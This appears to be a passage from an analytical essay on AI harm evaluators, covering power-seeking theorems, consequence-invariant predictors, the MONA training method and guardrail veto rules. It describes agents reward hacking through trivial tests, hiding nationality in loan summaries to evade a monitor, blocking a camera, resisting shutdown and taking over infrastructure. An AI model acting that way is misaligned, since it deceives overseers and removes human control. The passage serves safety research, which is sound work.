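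Turner and colleagues then ask which action is best for "most" reward functions. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Whenever one version makes going left the best choice, swapping rewards between the rooms gives a version that makes going right best. The reverse doesn't always hold, because the right room offers something extra. Going right is therefore best in at least as many versions as going left.

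Turner and colleagues' results depend heavily on the discount factor, γ. At γ = 0, the agent takes the best next reward, and if the rewards are random and independent, it is equally likely to go left or right. For every γ from 0 to 1, they prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal, but only where the possible futures after one action contain an exact copy of the possible futures after the other. They acknowledge that few environments meet this condition.

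Their more widely applicable theorem covers only γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, so temporary rewards make no difference. Such an agent does best by reaching the best state it can stay in forever. Shutdown is one state it can stay in forever, but there are usually many others. In the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings open. For most reward functions, the agent therefore does better by avoiding shutdown.

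For γ slightly below 1, they show that an action that strictly increases power at γ = 1 still does so, but they leave open whether it is also optimal for most reward functions. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most goals. All of this concerns optimal agents in finite models, while trained agents are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their environment.

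The theorems support the general idea that open options are worth more to an agent that looks further ahead, but they are less useful for choosing an evaluation horizon. Their γ describes the agent's planning, so it applies to the evaluator only if the agent's reward comes from a harm score with an equally long horizon. The theorems also don't establish the value of γ, between 0 and 1, at which the incentive becomes strong enough to worry about.

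### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems fall well short of showing that AI agents will try to disempower humanity. He distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will actually pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Predicting a catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, and a tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't establish it.

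Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also objects to counting reward functions. He points out that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of how many rearrangements of those values would favor something else. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping those values would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would multiply the rearrangements that favor a crime, but none of this makes him likely to commit one. Designers also don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good ones, but suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

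In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem about keeping options open implies that most reward functions favor going there, which would give us an easy way to make agents harmless. Someone might reply that a clever agent would recognize all those states as much the same, but they would then have to give up counting states, which was the reason for expecting the agent to avoid shutdown.

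Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defense against the 2024 version of this critique. He drops the assumption that agents maximize a discounted sum of rewards and considers agents that face a finite series of choices and may have any ranking of the final outcomes. He finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal for these agents in at least some sense. But he also proves that no such goal can rank all the options an agent might face, so knowing that power is useful often isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. Prediction improves when the agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would find that power useful whatever it wanted, but running one region's infrastructure gives an agent far less power than that.

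The argument for a short evaluation horizon survives most of these objections because it concerns one known objective. We can work out that plan C has the lowest fifty-year risk without counting reward functions. Thorstad's bank robbery example supports the argument in one respect, because he has other values that keep him from robbing a bank, while a harm score contains only the harms its designers put into it.

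However, his complaint that theorists overlook easy fixes does apply. Designers could add "an AI system holds control that people can't take back" to the list of harms. Plan C would then score close to 100% at every horizon, so a long one would no longer favor it. This should work reasonably well for an open seizure of infrastructure, but less well for renting servers, gaining access to databases or building up savings, which nobody would list as harms and which ordinary work often requires.

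Thorstad also examines an older theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, that resembles plan C more closely. Their agent moves resources between regions of a simplified universe. If it cares only a limited amount about what happens in one region, it will strip that region of resources whenever gains elsewhere make up for the loss. Thorstad replies that philosophers have long known about such trade-offs and have many ways to limit them. He suggests, for example, that the agent estimate the probability that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and then either multiply the act's value by that probability or ignore the act if the probability is too low.

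This is very nearly a harm evaluator, used as a harm score in one version and as a veto in the other. Thorstad doesn't say how far ahead people should look when they judge the act, and that could decide their verdict on plan C. People who considered only the first year would probably condemn a 5% risk of disaster, while people who considered their grandchildren might accept it.

### Fast systems and short payback times

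A short horizon helps only if the benefits of control arrive after the horizon ends, and a fast system may produce them sooner. Thorstad quotes computer scientist Stuart Russell's thought experiment in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system reads all the medical literature within hours and gives every living person tumors within weeks to test its drugs on them. An evaluator with a one-year horizon would count both the harm and any early benefits of the experiment, while one with a horizon of a few hours would count neither.

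The unit of time matters a great deal, as replacing years with hours in the running example shows. Suppose a company's computer network is under attack and faces a 1% chance of a serious breach every hour. An agent could take over all the administrator accounts, which carries an immediate 5% risk of a breach but cuts the hourly chance to 0.2%. The takeover scores better if the evaluator looks more than 6.4 hours ahead. Over a full day, the risk is 9.5% with the takeover and 21.4% without it, so even an evaluator that looked only one day ahead would favor the takeover. That might be the right response to the attack, but the agent would still hold the accounts afterward.

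A one-day horizon is almost four times the payback time here, even though it sounds extremely short next to a fifty-year one. Calendar time is therefore a poor measure of how short-sighted an evaluator is. A designer would do better to compare the horizon with the payback time for control, but that depends on the danger and the agent's skill, so a horizon that is safe for one agent may be too long for its successor.

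Thorstad doubts that a capable system would behave as Russell imagines. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumors. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models don't interpret instructions so crudely, but weaker evidence about an agent that has learned, through training on a harm score, which plans score best.

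### Aims that the evaluator didn't create

Shortening the evaluation horizon removes only the incentive that the evaluator creates. The agent may have long-term aims from elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues suggest that systems trained on human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that later training which rewards outputs for their effects on people makes the problem worse. If an agent already aims to control the region in ten years, an evaluator that looks one year ahead won't reward or detect that aim, so it could still miss a takeover carried out in fifty small steps.

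Some evidence suggests that language models give weight to the distant future. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between $1,000 immediately and another sum, from half as much to thirty times as much, after a delay of 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fit a hyperbolic curve, which gives a reward t years away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). In the long run, this weight falls much more slowly than under ordinary exponential discounting. If both curves give a reward one year away a weight of one half, the hyperbolic curve gives a reward ten years away a weight of 9%, while the exponential curve gives it 0.1%. Stated choices about hypothetical money don't show that a model would make plans over such periods, and the main analysis excluded models with inconsistent choices. Still, the results suggest that a model's own preferences can extend well beyond a short evaluation window.

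A designer could also try to make the agent myopic, for instance by rewarding it only for what happens within a short, sealed-off episode. But *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) finds that when an agent has a limited budget and may not survive, its best strategy can be risk-seeking over a short horizon and become risk-neutral or risk-averse as the horizon grows. If the people who rely on such an agent care about a longer period than it does, it will take risks that they would reject.

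Suppose, for example, that a safe action earns 1 point, and a gamble earns 2 points but has a 20% chance of ending the agent's run. With one step left, the gamble is better because there are no later points to lose. With many steps left, the 20% chance of losing all later points outweighs the extra point. An agent that plans perfectly gambles when it has four steps or fewer left and takes the safe action when it has five or more. Plan B is a similar gamble, and the agents most likely to choose it are those that don't expect to reach year 5.

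An experiment could directly test this argument's central claim by giving the same agents the same objective with different horizons and measuring how much money, access or control they acquired beyond what the task required. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. The closest is *CEO-Bench* (2026), in which AI agents run a simulated company and try to maximize its cash balance. When the researchers cut the simulation from 500 days to 50, every model they tested finished with no more cash than it had at the start. The study measured the final balance, not how the agents acquired resources, and agents that can't yet turn a profit in 50 days are poor subjects for testing whether a longer horizon would lead them to seek control.

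## The case for long forecasts without rewards for distant outcomes

A short evaluation horizon stops an evaluator from crediting a takeover with the disasters it averts, but it also makes the evaluator miss harm that arrives late. On the third view, designers can avoid this trade-off by changing how they train their systems. Forecasting the year 2076 doesn't have to give a system a stake in what happens then. But if training rewards the system for how 2076 turns out, it can gain by influencing the fifty years in between. If no reward depends on distant outcomes, the evaluator can look as far ahead as its knowledge allows.

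This view has one version for training the evaluator and another for training the agent. Bengio and colleagues have worked out the evaluator version in theory for their disinterested predictor, and Farquhar and colleagues have tested the agent version in small experiments with MONA.

### How a forecast can make itself true

Suppose a well-known system forecasts whether a bank will fail this year. If it announces 20%, most depositors stay calm and the bank has a 20% chance of failing. If it announces 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 99% chance of failing. Both forecasts are accurate, but they earn different scores.

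A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. When the announced probability p is correct, the expected error is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the calm forecast and about 0.01 for the alarming one. Training that rewards low error after the event therefore favors a system that causes the bank to fail, even though nobody intended that result.

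Researchers call it performative prediction when a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. A harm evaluator is especially prone to this because its forecasts determine which actions go ahead. If it blocks a plan, nobody finds out whether the plan would have caused a disaster. So if training rewarded an evaluator for accuracy on the plans that went ahead, it could improve its score by blocking every plan whose outcome was hard to predict.

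Plan C in the running example, the takeover of a region's infrastructure, would also raise such an evaluator's score. If the takeover cuts the region's disaster risk from 1% to 0.2% a year, the expected squared error of a correct forecast falls from 0.0099 to 0.0020 for each year. This is a drop of about 80%, and it occurs because a region with fewer disasters is easier to forecast. With a feedback horizon of fifty years, the evaluator would gain from this reduction every year.

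### Training on a fixed record

Bengio and colleagues try to remove this incentive with what they call consequence-invariant training. Developers fix the dataset before training starts, then train the predictor to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities obtained by updating some starting assumptions (the prior) on the data. The training loss measures the predictor's distance from the posterior and is zero only when the two match.

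Neither events after deployment nor predictions of those events may affect the loss, the updates to the predictor or the choice of which saved version to release. The rule forbids a company from running two versions for a year and keeping the one whose warnings led to fewer accidents, even though most engineers would call that ordinary quality control.

The predictor is still trained to predict future events. It loses points if its forecast differs from what the data support, but not if the forecast leads to a bad outcome. It can learn about slow effects without waiting for them, because the design assumes that the same causes operate in the past and the future. For example, a dataset that ends today can cover the fifty years after a dam was built in 1970. The feedback horizon can therefore be zero while the evaluation horizon is fifty years, though the forecasts may still be poor.

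Bengio and colleagues describe one way to build such a loss, which has two parts:

J = J_past + J_future.

The first part fits the predictor's account of how the world works to the data. The second part extends that account to the future but can't change it. Otherwise, training might adjust the predictor's beliefs about the past because of what they imply about the future. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet shown that this construction meets their formal definition of invariance.

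The design records most text as something a particular person or group claimed, so that the predictor doesn't pick up human drives from the writing. A Flat Earth website goes into the dataset as evidence that its writers made a claim about gravity, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to carry out a plan across many answers.

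When someone deploys the predictor, ordinary program code decides what to release. In the bank example, the code would ask what would happen if it announced 20%, then 99%, and so on. It looks for an announcement that remains correct once people have reacted to it:

q = Q(the bank fails | we announce q),

where Q is the predictor's estimate. Both 20% and 99% satisfy this equation, and the code chooses between them by an explicit rule, such as taking the one with less predicted harm. Sometimes no announcement works. If drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam is above 50%, a high forecast prevents the jam and a low one causes it. The code then has to release the least inaccurate forecast it can find.

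The case is weaker on what happens between training runs. Developers may add deployment results to a later dataset as ordinary observations, but those results aren't supposed to influence which future predictors get selected. That would be hard to enforce. If a laboratory abandons a design after an embarrassing forecast, deployment results have influenced the selection, even if the training code never refers to them.

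### The random walk and the target at zero

Bengio and colleagues use symmetry to define exactly what it means for a predictor to have no stake in the outcome. Imagine relabeling the possible futures so that each one swaps places with another, without changing the past or any of the prior probabilities. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under every such relabeling σ:

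Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

Here Q(y | x) is the probability the predictor gives to y when x is true. If a predictor favored one of two futures that the prior treats alike, some relabeling would reveal the difference. Bengio and colleagues prove that no relabeling reveals such a difference in the Bayesian posterior.

Their main example is a random walk. A marker starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. Before each move, the predictor announces the probability of a step to the right. This announcement sets the real probability, so announcing 60% makes it 60%, but the real probability always stays between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, and a predictor could influence where the marker goes without ever making an error.

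The symmetry comes from swapping left and right. Every sequence of random moves has a mirror image that was equally likely at the start, so an invariant predictor must give a right step at position z the same probability as a left step at position −z. Let b(z) be the announced probability of a right step minus one half. Then

b(−z) = −b(z), and so b(0) = 0.

No invariant predictor can steer the marker to +5 from every position. To do so, a predictor would have to favor right steps at every position below 5, including 2 and −2, but if b(2) is positive, the symmetry makes b(−2) negative. The same argument rules out every other single target except zero.

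Zero is an exception because it is its own mirror image. A predictor that favors steps toward zero from both sides satisfies the equation. If it always forecast a 75% chance of a step toward zero, the marker would spend about 78% of its time within one step of zero. If it always forecast 50%, the marker would be about eight steps from zero, on average, after a hundred turns. A predictor that pushes the marker outward, to +5 on one side and −5 on the other, also satisfies the equation if the two pushes are equally strong.

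Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the exception for zero. They also note that the protection depends on how many relabelings move an event to a separate one that the predictor's language can describe. They call this dependence a critical caveat and leave it for later work. In a variant of the example, the marker moves around a circle from a random starting point, so all positions are equivalent and an invariant predictor can't steer toward any of them.

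Real harms probably look more like the number line than the circle. It is hard to think of a relabeling that would swap a region that suffers a disaster with one that doesn't and leave everything else unchanged. A calm, tightly controlled region might even resemble the target at zero, a special state that few symmetries move. The example explains the definition well, but it offers only weak reassurance about a predictor that could make the world easier to predict.

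### The bound on dangerous predictors

A predictor that is still learning makes errors, and they needn't be symmetric. Bengio and colleagues therefore require invariance only of the training process, and use a separate argument to bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount over the whole deployment, compared with giving no answers. Their result is

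P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both factors are defined by sorting all possible predictors into bands, each containing predictors with nearly the same training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction of dangerous predictors within a band.

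In each band, the fraction of dangerous predictors starts at R_shell or less, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The overall chance of a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed R_shell × C_bad. For example, if R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion instead, the bound would be 1, which is useless.

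The argument therefore depends on R_shell and C_bad both being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but do not prove. They expect R_shell to be small because a serious harm would require many mistakes that fit together. They expect C_bad to be small because the training signal never refers to consequences, so training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident. They acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly.

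Their illustration is a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm through gradual influence, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If each wrong approval had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The authors stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the 1% is only illustrative.

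However, the errors are probably not independent here. A predictor that had never learned how gradual influence harms people would make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. According to the technical appendix, the rarity argument can collapse in a similar case, where the harmful errors line up with directions in which many predictors have similar losses. The problem is particularly serious for long horizons, because underestimating slow harm is a simple mistake that affects thousands of forecasts in the same direction. The design requires training to give real weight to questions about harm, which should heavily penalize such a mistake, but a partly trained predictor could still make it.

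Bengio and colleagues propose testing the claim about R_shell by training many predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, though finding none wouldn't prove it. A simpler result doesn't require C_bad to be small, but it holds only in the limit. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the system is then as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail, but someone still has to show that this is safe enough.

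### Training the agent one step at a time

The second version of the view changes the agent's training rather than the evaluator's. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, without the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning would add. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in a simple causal model, the MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or later rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for instance by making a bad plan sound good, but it can't gain from preparing a deception whose reward comes later.

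MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in an unwanted way through two or more interdependent steps. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether a reward at the end could affect the training of earlier steps.

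**Writing tests and code.** The first setting is the programming task described earlier, in which the agent's code has to pass the agent's own tests. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, trained on 649 problems. The model was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the prompt told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. Another copy of the model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem.

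After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to game a problem about sorting a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. This earned slightly more reward than an honest solution, because each character of code reduced the reward by 0.002 points and calling Python's sorting function takes eight more characters. The MONA agent sorted the list. Later, the ordinary agent moved on to programs that always returned the same value. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary reinforcement learning achieved a higher training reward, but MONA's code did better on good tests that the agent hadn't written.

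**Loan applications.** In the second setting, the agent summarizes a loan application, then accepts or rejects it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalizes any reference to nationality. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that Welsh applicants should always get the loan and English applicants never should, while income and expenses predict the right decision only 70% of the time. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent that uses only the finances averages at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

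Ordinary reinforcement learning beat that score with almost no penalties from the monitor, because the agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was listed as Welsh, the summary made her finances sound healthy. When the researchers changed only her nationality, the summary included a warning that she had very little money left over. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made no real difference to its performance.

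In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded references to nationality, but the agent still hid them. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. The result is therefore better evidence that rewards for outcomes can teach agents to use hidden signals than that monitors drive agents to hide things.

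The third setting is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in, so the designers expect the agent to push in only one. But the agent can block the camera's view with one of the boxes and then push both into the hole.

Here the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. With longer horizons, it blocked the camera more often. MONA could also remove the habit from an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

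When Farquhar and colleagues made the trick harder by requiring two or three boxes to block the camera, training could look further ahead before the agent learned to do it. The length of the trick is similar to the time a takeover would need before it benefited the agent. A horizon is safe if it is too short for any trick to increase the agent's reward, but designers usually won't know how short that is.

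### Noisy approval and approval based on outcomes

An overseer's foresight will be imperfect, so Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval in the camera setting. As the errors grew, the one-step agent became less reliable, and agents needed a longer training horizon to perform well. Even with large errors, they found a horizon at which the agent did well without blocking the camera. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it blocked the camera less than it did with very noisy approval, so approval based on poor foresight can be worse than no approval.

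The language-model settings support the same point less directly. Approval in these settings did not depend on test coverage or on almost anything about the quality of a loan summary, and MONA still produced competent agents. But these tasks had only two steps, and an overseer of a project with thousands of steps would have many more chances to be wrong.

Better foresight can also undo the protection if it comes from observing outcomes. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let that copy make the decision, and used the resulting score as approval. The agent learned the trick again, writing summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality without any explicit mention of it. Training was still one-step, but the approval now depended on outcomes, so the agent could again gain by manipulating them.

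A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored such arrangements, including one in which an opening bid of 0.0001 signaled that the bidder could afford a high price and 0.01 signaled that it could not. But they never settled on any, so the experiment could not test whether MONA would prevent them.

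### What MONA costs

MONA agents will almost always earn less reward than agents that optimize over the full task, and some of the lost reward would have come from good plans. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer judging moves in advance would have rated it poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

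The agent can still do more than copy its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would expect to earn after the action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. People can also often recognize a good plan they couldn't have invented. But the overseer won't approve a plan that nobody can understand, whether it is dangerous or excellent.

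MONA also does not prevent tricks that an agent can complete within one step. In the programming task, the agent could read the expected answers in the tests and write code that prints them. Designers would have to keep each step small enough to judge, which might mean very small steps for a very capable system.

A shorter horizon is not guaranteed to be safer, nor is a longer one guaranteed to earn more. In a small decision problem from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A one-step agent could also take the first step of a trick because that step happened to look good, though this seems much less dangerous than searching for tricks.

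Because of this drawback, MONA's creators advised developers in January 2025 to improve monitoring instead of using MONA on the systems of the time. That advice depended on people still being able to notice and correct reward hacking before it did serious damage.

### When the overseer approves of the takeover

The main objection to this view is that an agent can learn to build capacity without any reward for distant outcomes. Suppose the overseer is a harm evaluator that looks fifty years ahead, and its approval equals how many percentage points a plan lowers the chance of disaster compared with ordinary work. Plan C lowers that chance from 39.5% to 14.0%, so the agent gets 25.5 points as soon as it starts the takeover. Training over one step is enough to teach the agent that starting the takeover is rewarded. If the evaluator looked only one year ahead, the agent would lose 4.2 points for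 the same plan.

The agent doesn't need foresight of its own. If the takeover consists of fifty small steps and the evaluator recognizes each as progress, the evaluator gives each step some approval, and training reinforces the steps one at a time.

Farquhar and colleagues in effect proved a general form of this objection, though they present it as a point in MONA's favor. They show that if the approval for each action equals the future reward that an optimal long-term planner would expect, one-step training produces an optimal long-term plan. This is useful when the long-term goal is good, but if the goal is to minimize the chance of disaster over fifty years, and a takeover achieves that, an overseer who gives this approval trains the agent to take over.

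The disinterested predictor has the same difficulty. Its training gives it no reason to bias a forecast in either direction, and the honest fifty-year forecast favors plan C.

Separating forecasts from rewards removes the reward for steering distant events and for tampering with an evaluator or sensor to improve later scores, but it doesn't determine what the evaluator approves.

A very good evaluator could weaken the separation. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval from safer to less safe. Near the safe end, the overseer judges whether an action looks useful without seeing what follows. Relying on a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, is riskier. In the loan task, traders might spot the hidden hint about nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward a trick without knowing about it. A simulator that plays out the agent's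 whole plan is riskier still. If it were perfect, the agent would have much the same incentives as under ordinary reinforcement learning. An evaluator that could reliably forecast the results of a plan fifty years ahead would come close to being such a simulator.

### How the proponents could answer

Farquhar and colleagues could reply that approval should reflect what people understand and endorse. A human overseer can see that plan C is a takeover and refuse to approve it, whatever the fifty-year total. The agent then gains nothing by proposing the plan or by preparing a disguised version over many steps. This seems right, but the overseer is then using something besides the harm estimate. The reply also works less well if the overseer has handed the judgment to a forecaster because the plans are too complicated for people.

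Bengio and colleagues have a more direct answer, already suggested for plan C, which is to count the accumulation of power as a harm. Their examples of harmful events include a concentration of economic, computational or political resources above a set threshold in a single actor, whether that actor is the AI system or someone else. They also include any action that meaningfully reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system. When such events count as harms, a long horizon becomes an advantage, because an evaluator that predicts what fifty small purchases will lead to can flag the first one.

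This is the strongest reason to prefer the third view to a short horizon, but it depends heavily on the list of harmful events. Bengio and colleagues call choosing these events a very difficult question and leave it unresolved. They add that a definition able to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human aims. They argue that the definition can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and never the predictor's training. That protects the predictor, but an agent that trains on the guardrail's scores would still be optimizing against the definition and would tend to find its gaps.

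The new entry on the list can also bring back capacity building. Suppose a rival company has a 30% chance of gaining control of the region's electricity within twenty years. The agent could cut this to 10% by buying power stations while staying just below the threshold. Its purchases would lower the probability of the harm that designers added to stop it from gathering power. Designers could instead count only the agent's own power, but then the evaluator would not object to a plan that put someone else in control.

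## Whether the harm estimate only blocks plans or also chooses them

A harm forecast affects what an agent does only through the rule that designers write to turn forecasts into decisions. If the plan with the lowest forecast fifty-year risk puts the agent in charge of a region's infrastructure, one rule can lead to a takeover and another to ordinary work. A veto only removes options, but with a long evaluation horizon it can still push an agent toward particular plans, so it is less safe than it looks.

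### Four rules at fifty years

In the running example, the chance of disaster over fifty years is 39.5% under inaction or plan A (ordinary work), 51.6% under plan B (the shortcut with a hidden flaw) and 14.0% under plan C (the takeover). The table applies four rules to these figures. An absolute veto uses a plan's total risk, while a relative veto uses how much the plan raises risk above inaction.

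| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score: choose the plan with the least total risk | second | last | chosen |
| Absolute veto: reject a total above 15% | fails | fails | passes |
| Relative veto: reject a rise of more than 5 points over inaction | passes | fails | passes |
| Added-harm score: count points above inaction, with no credit for points below it | 0 | 12.1 | 0 |

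Ranking the plans by harm score selects C, as the argument for a short horizon predicts. The absolute veto leads to the same plan without any ranking. It rejects A and B, and would reject inaction too if inaction had to pass, so an agent that wants to get anything done has to choose C and take over the infrastructure. This happens at any threshold from 14.0% to just under 39.5%. With a one-year horizon, an absolute veto at 2% passes A and B and rejects C. Lengthening the horizon can therefore make the takeover, which the veto used to forbid, the only plan that passes.

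Stopping when no plan passes the veto works only if the harm can't happen while the agent does nothing. Bengio and colleagues' 2024 experiment met this condition. It used a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which explodes and ends the game if a pull pays out more than a set limit. The guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a threshold, and the game stops if all ten are forbidden. Stopping is harmless there because the machine can't explode unless someone plays it. But the region can suffer a disaster while the agent does nothing, so stopping leaves it with the 39.5% risk that the veto was meant to rule out.

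The relative veto is a clear improvement because it allows ordinary work and blocks the flawed shortcut. But it treats A and C alike, so the agent chooses between them according to its own aims, and controlling infrastructure helps with many aims.

The added-harm score also ranks A and C equally. If it gave credit for averted harm, C would score 25.5 points better than A, so withholding that credit stops the evaluator itself from pushing the agent toward power. But the score doesn't push the agent away from power either. If C is faster than A, an agent trained on this score together with a reward for speed will still choose C.

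### A veto measured in log-odds

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 is a relative veto, but it measures the rise in log-odds instead of percentage points. The log-odds of an event with probability p are logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). For a proposed answer q, the guardrail calculates

rise = max(0, logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, abstain)),

where H is the specified harm, c is the context and Q is the predictor's estimate. The program code withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold α. An answer that would lower the chance of harm has a rise of zero, so it earns no credit for doing so. With any α above zero, this makes no difference to which answers pass, but it would matter if someone used the number as a score.

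Both probabilities describe interventions. The predictor estimates what would happen if the code released the answer, which can differ from what usually happens when such answers appear. For example, ambulances are often near injured people, but sending one doesn't injure anyone.

Using log-odds makes the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters. An action that raises the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point to the probability, but it adds 2.3 to the log-odds. When harm is already likely, the same rise in log-odds requires a much larger change in probability. This affects the running example, where harm becomes likely just because the window gets longer.

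| Evaluation horizon | Rise for plan B | Rise for plan C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 1.69 |
| 6 years | 1.66 | 0.05 |
| 10 years | 1.28 | 0 |
| 50 years | 0.49 | 0 |

Suppose α is 1, which allows an action to multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7. The guardrail then blocks C at one year and B at six or ten years, but it blocks neither at fifty. B's flaw is just as dangerous as before, and the forecasts in the table are all correct. A designer who lengthens the horizon would therefore also have to lower the threshold, or the guardrail will become more permissive toward the delayed harm that a long horizon is supposed to catch.

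The 2026 design can also use predicted harm to choose as well as to block. As in the bank example, its program code can use the harm estimate to pick between self-fulfilling forecasts. For example, the system might have to forecast whether the region will hand its infrastructure to an AI agent. If it announces 90%, people take the handover for granted and it probably happens. If it announces 5%, they lose interest. Both forecasts would be accurate, and a rule that favors fewer disasters over the next fifty years would announce 90%. An auditor could see why the code made this choice, but would still have to notice that the safer-looking forecast brings about a takeover.

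### When abstaining is dangerous

The log-odds guardrail suits only settings where abstaining is the conservative option. Bengio and colleagues say that for agents that act, the system needs a conservative default action or policy to fall back on.

A bad baseline can make a bad plan look acceptable. Suppose an agent operates a dam during a flood. Doing nothing carries a 30% risk of deaths, opening the gates immediately carries a 10% risk to people downstream, and warning those people before opening the gates carries a 1% risk. If the agent proposes to open the gates immediately, a relative veto that uses doing nothing as its baseline allows the plan, because 10% is less than 30%. The veto doesn't compare the plan with warning people first. If the baseline were the dam's standard emergency procedure, which presumably includes a warning, the veto would block the plan.

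An agent's earlier actions can also make abstention more dangerous. If an agent runs the power grid and nobody else remembers how, abstaining might cause a blackout. If abstaining carries a 50% risk of disaster, a proposal with a 40% risk passes. This kind of veto therefore restrains the agent less as the agent becomes more indispensable. This can happen even with a short horizon, though a long one may help the evaluator predict the dependence and block the actions that would create it.

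### Failing to prevent harm

The choice of rule raises the old question of whether an agent is responsible for disasters it merely fails to prevent. The harm score and the absolute veto count these disasters, while the two rules that compare plans with inaction do not.

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm." An agent that applied the inaction clause literally over fifty years would have to choose plan C, because if it did ordinary work instead, it would allow disasters it could have prevented.

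Deleting the clause creates a different problem. As SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics* notes, the robots in Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot" (1947) lack it. A character in the story explains that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. Letting go is harmless while the robot can still step in, and failing to step in is only inaction. A harm evaluator could likewise find both steps harmless if it judged the release on the assumption that the agent would catch the weight, then treated the failure to catch it as a harmless default. So even an agent with no general duty to rescue people needs to be held responsible for dangers it created.

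Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to turn part of the law into rules for planning software. Their main rule, "dont-disturb", names a condition that, if true at the start, must still be true after every step of the plan. In their example, an agent has to free disk space without deleting any file that lacks a backup. When a step threatens the condition, the planner can add another step that removes the threat, such as copying the file to tape, or look for a different way to reach the goal. If neither works, the agent refuses the order.

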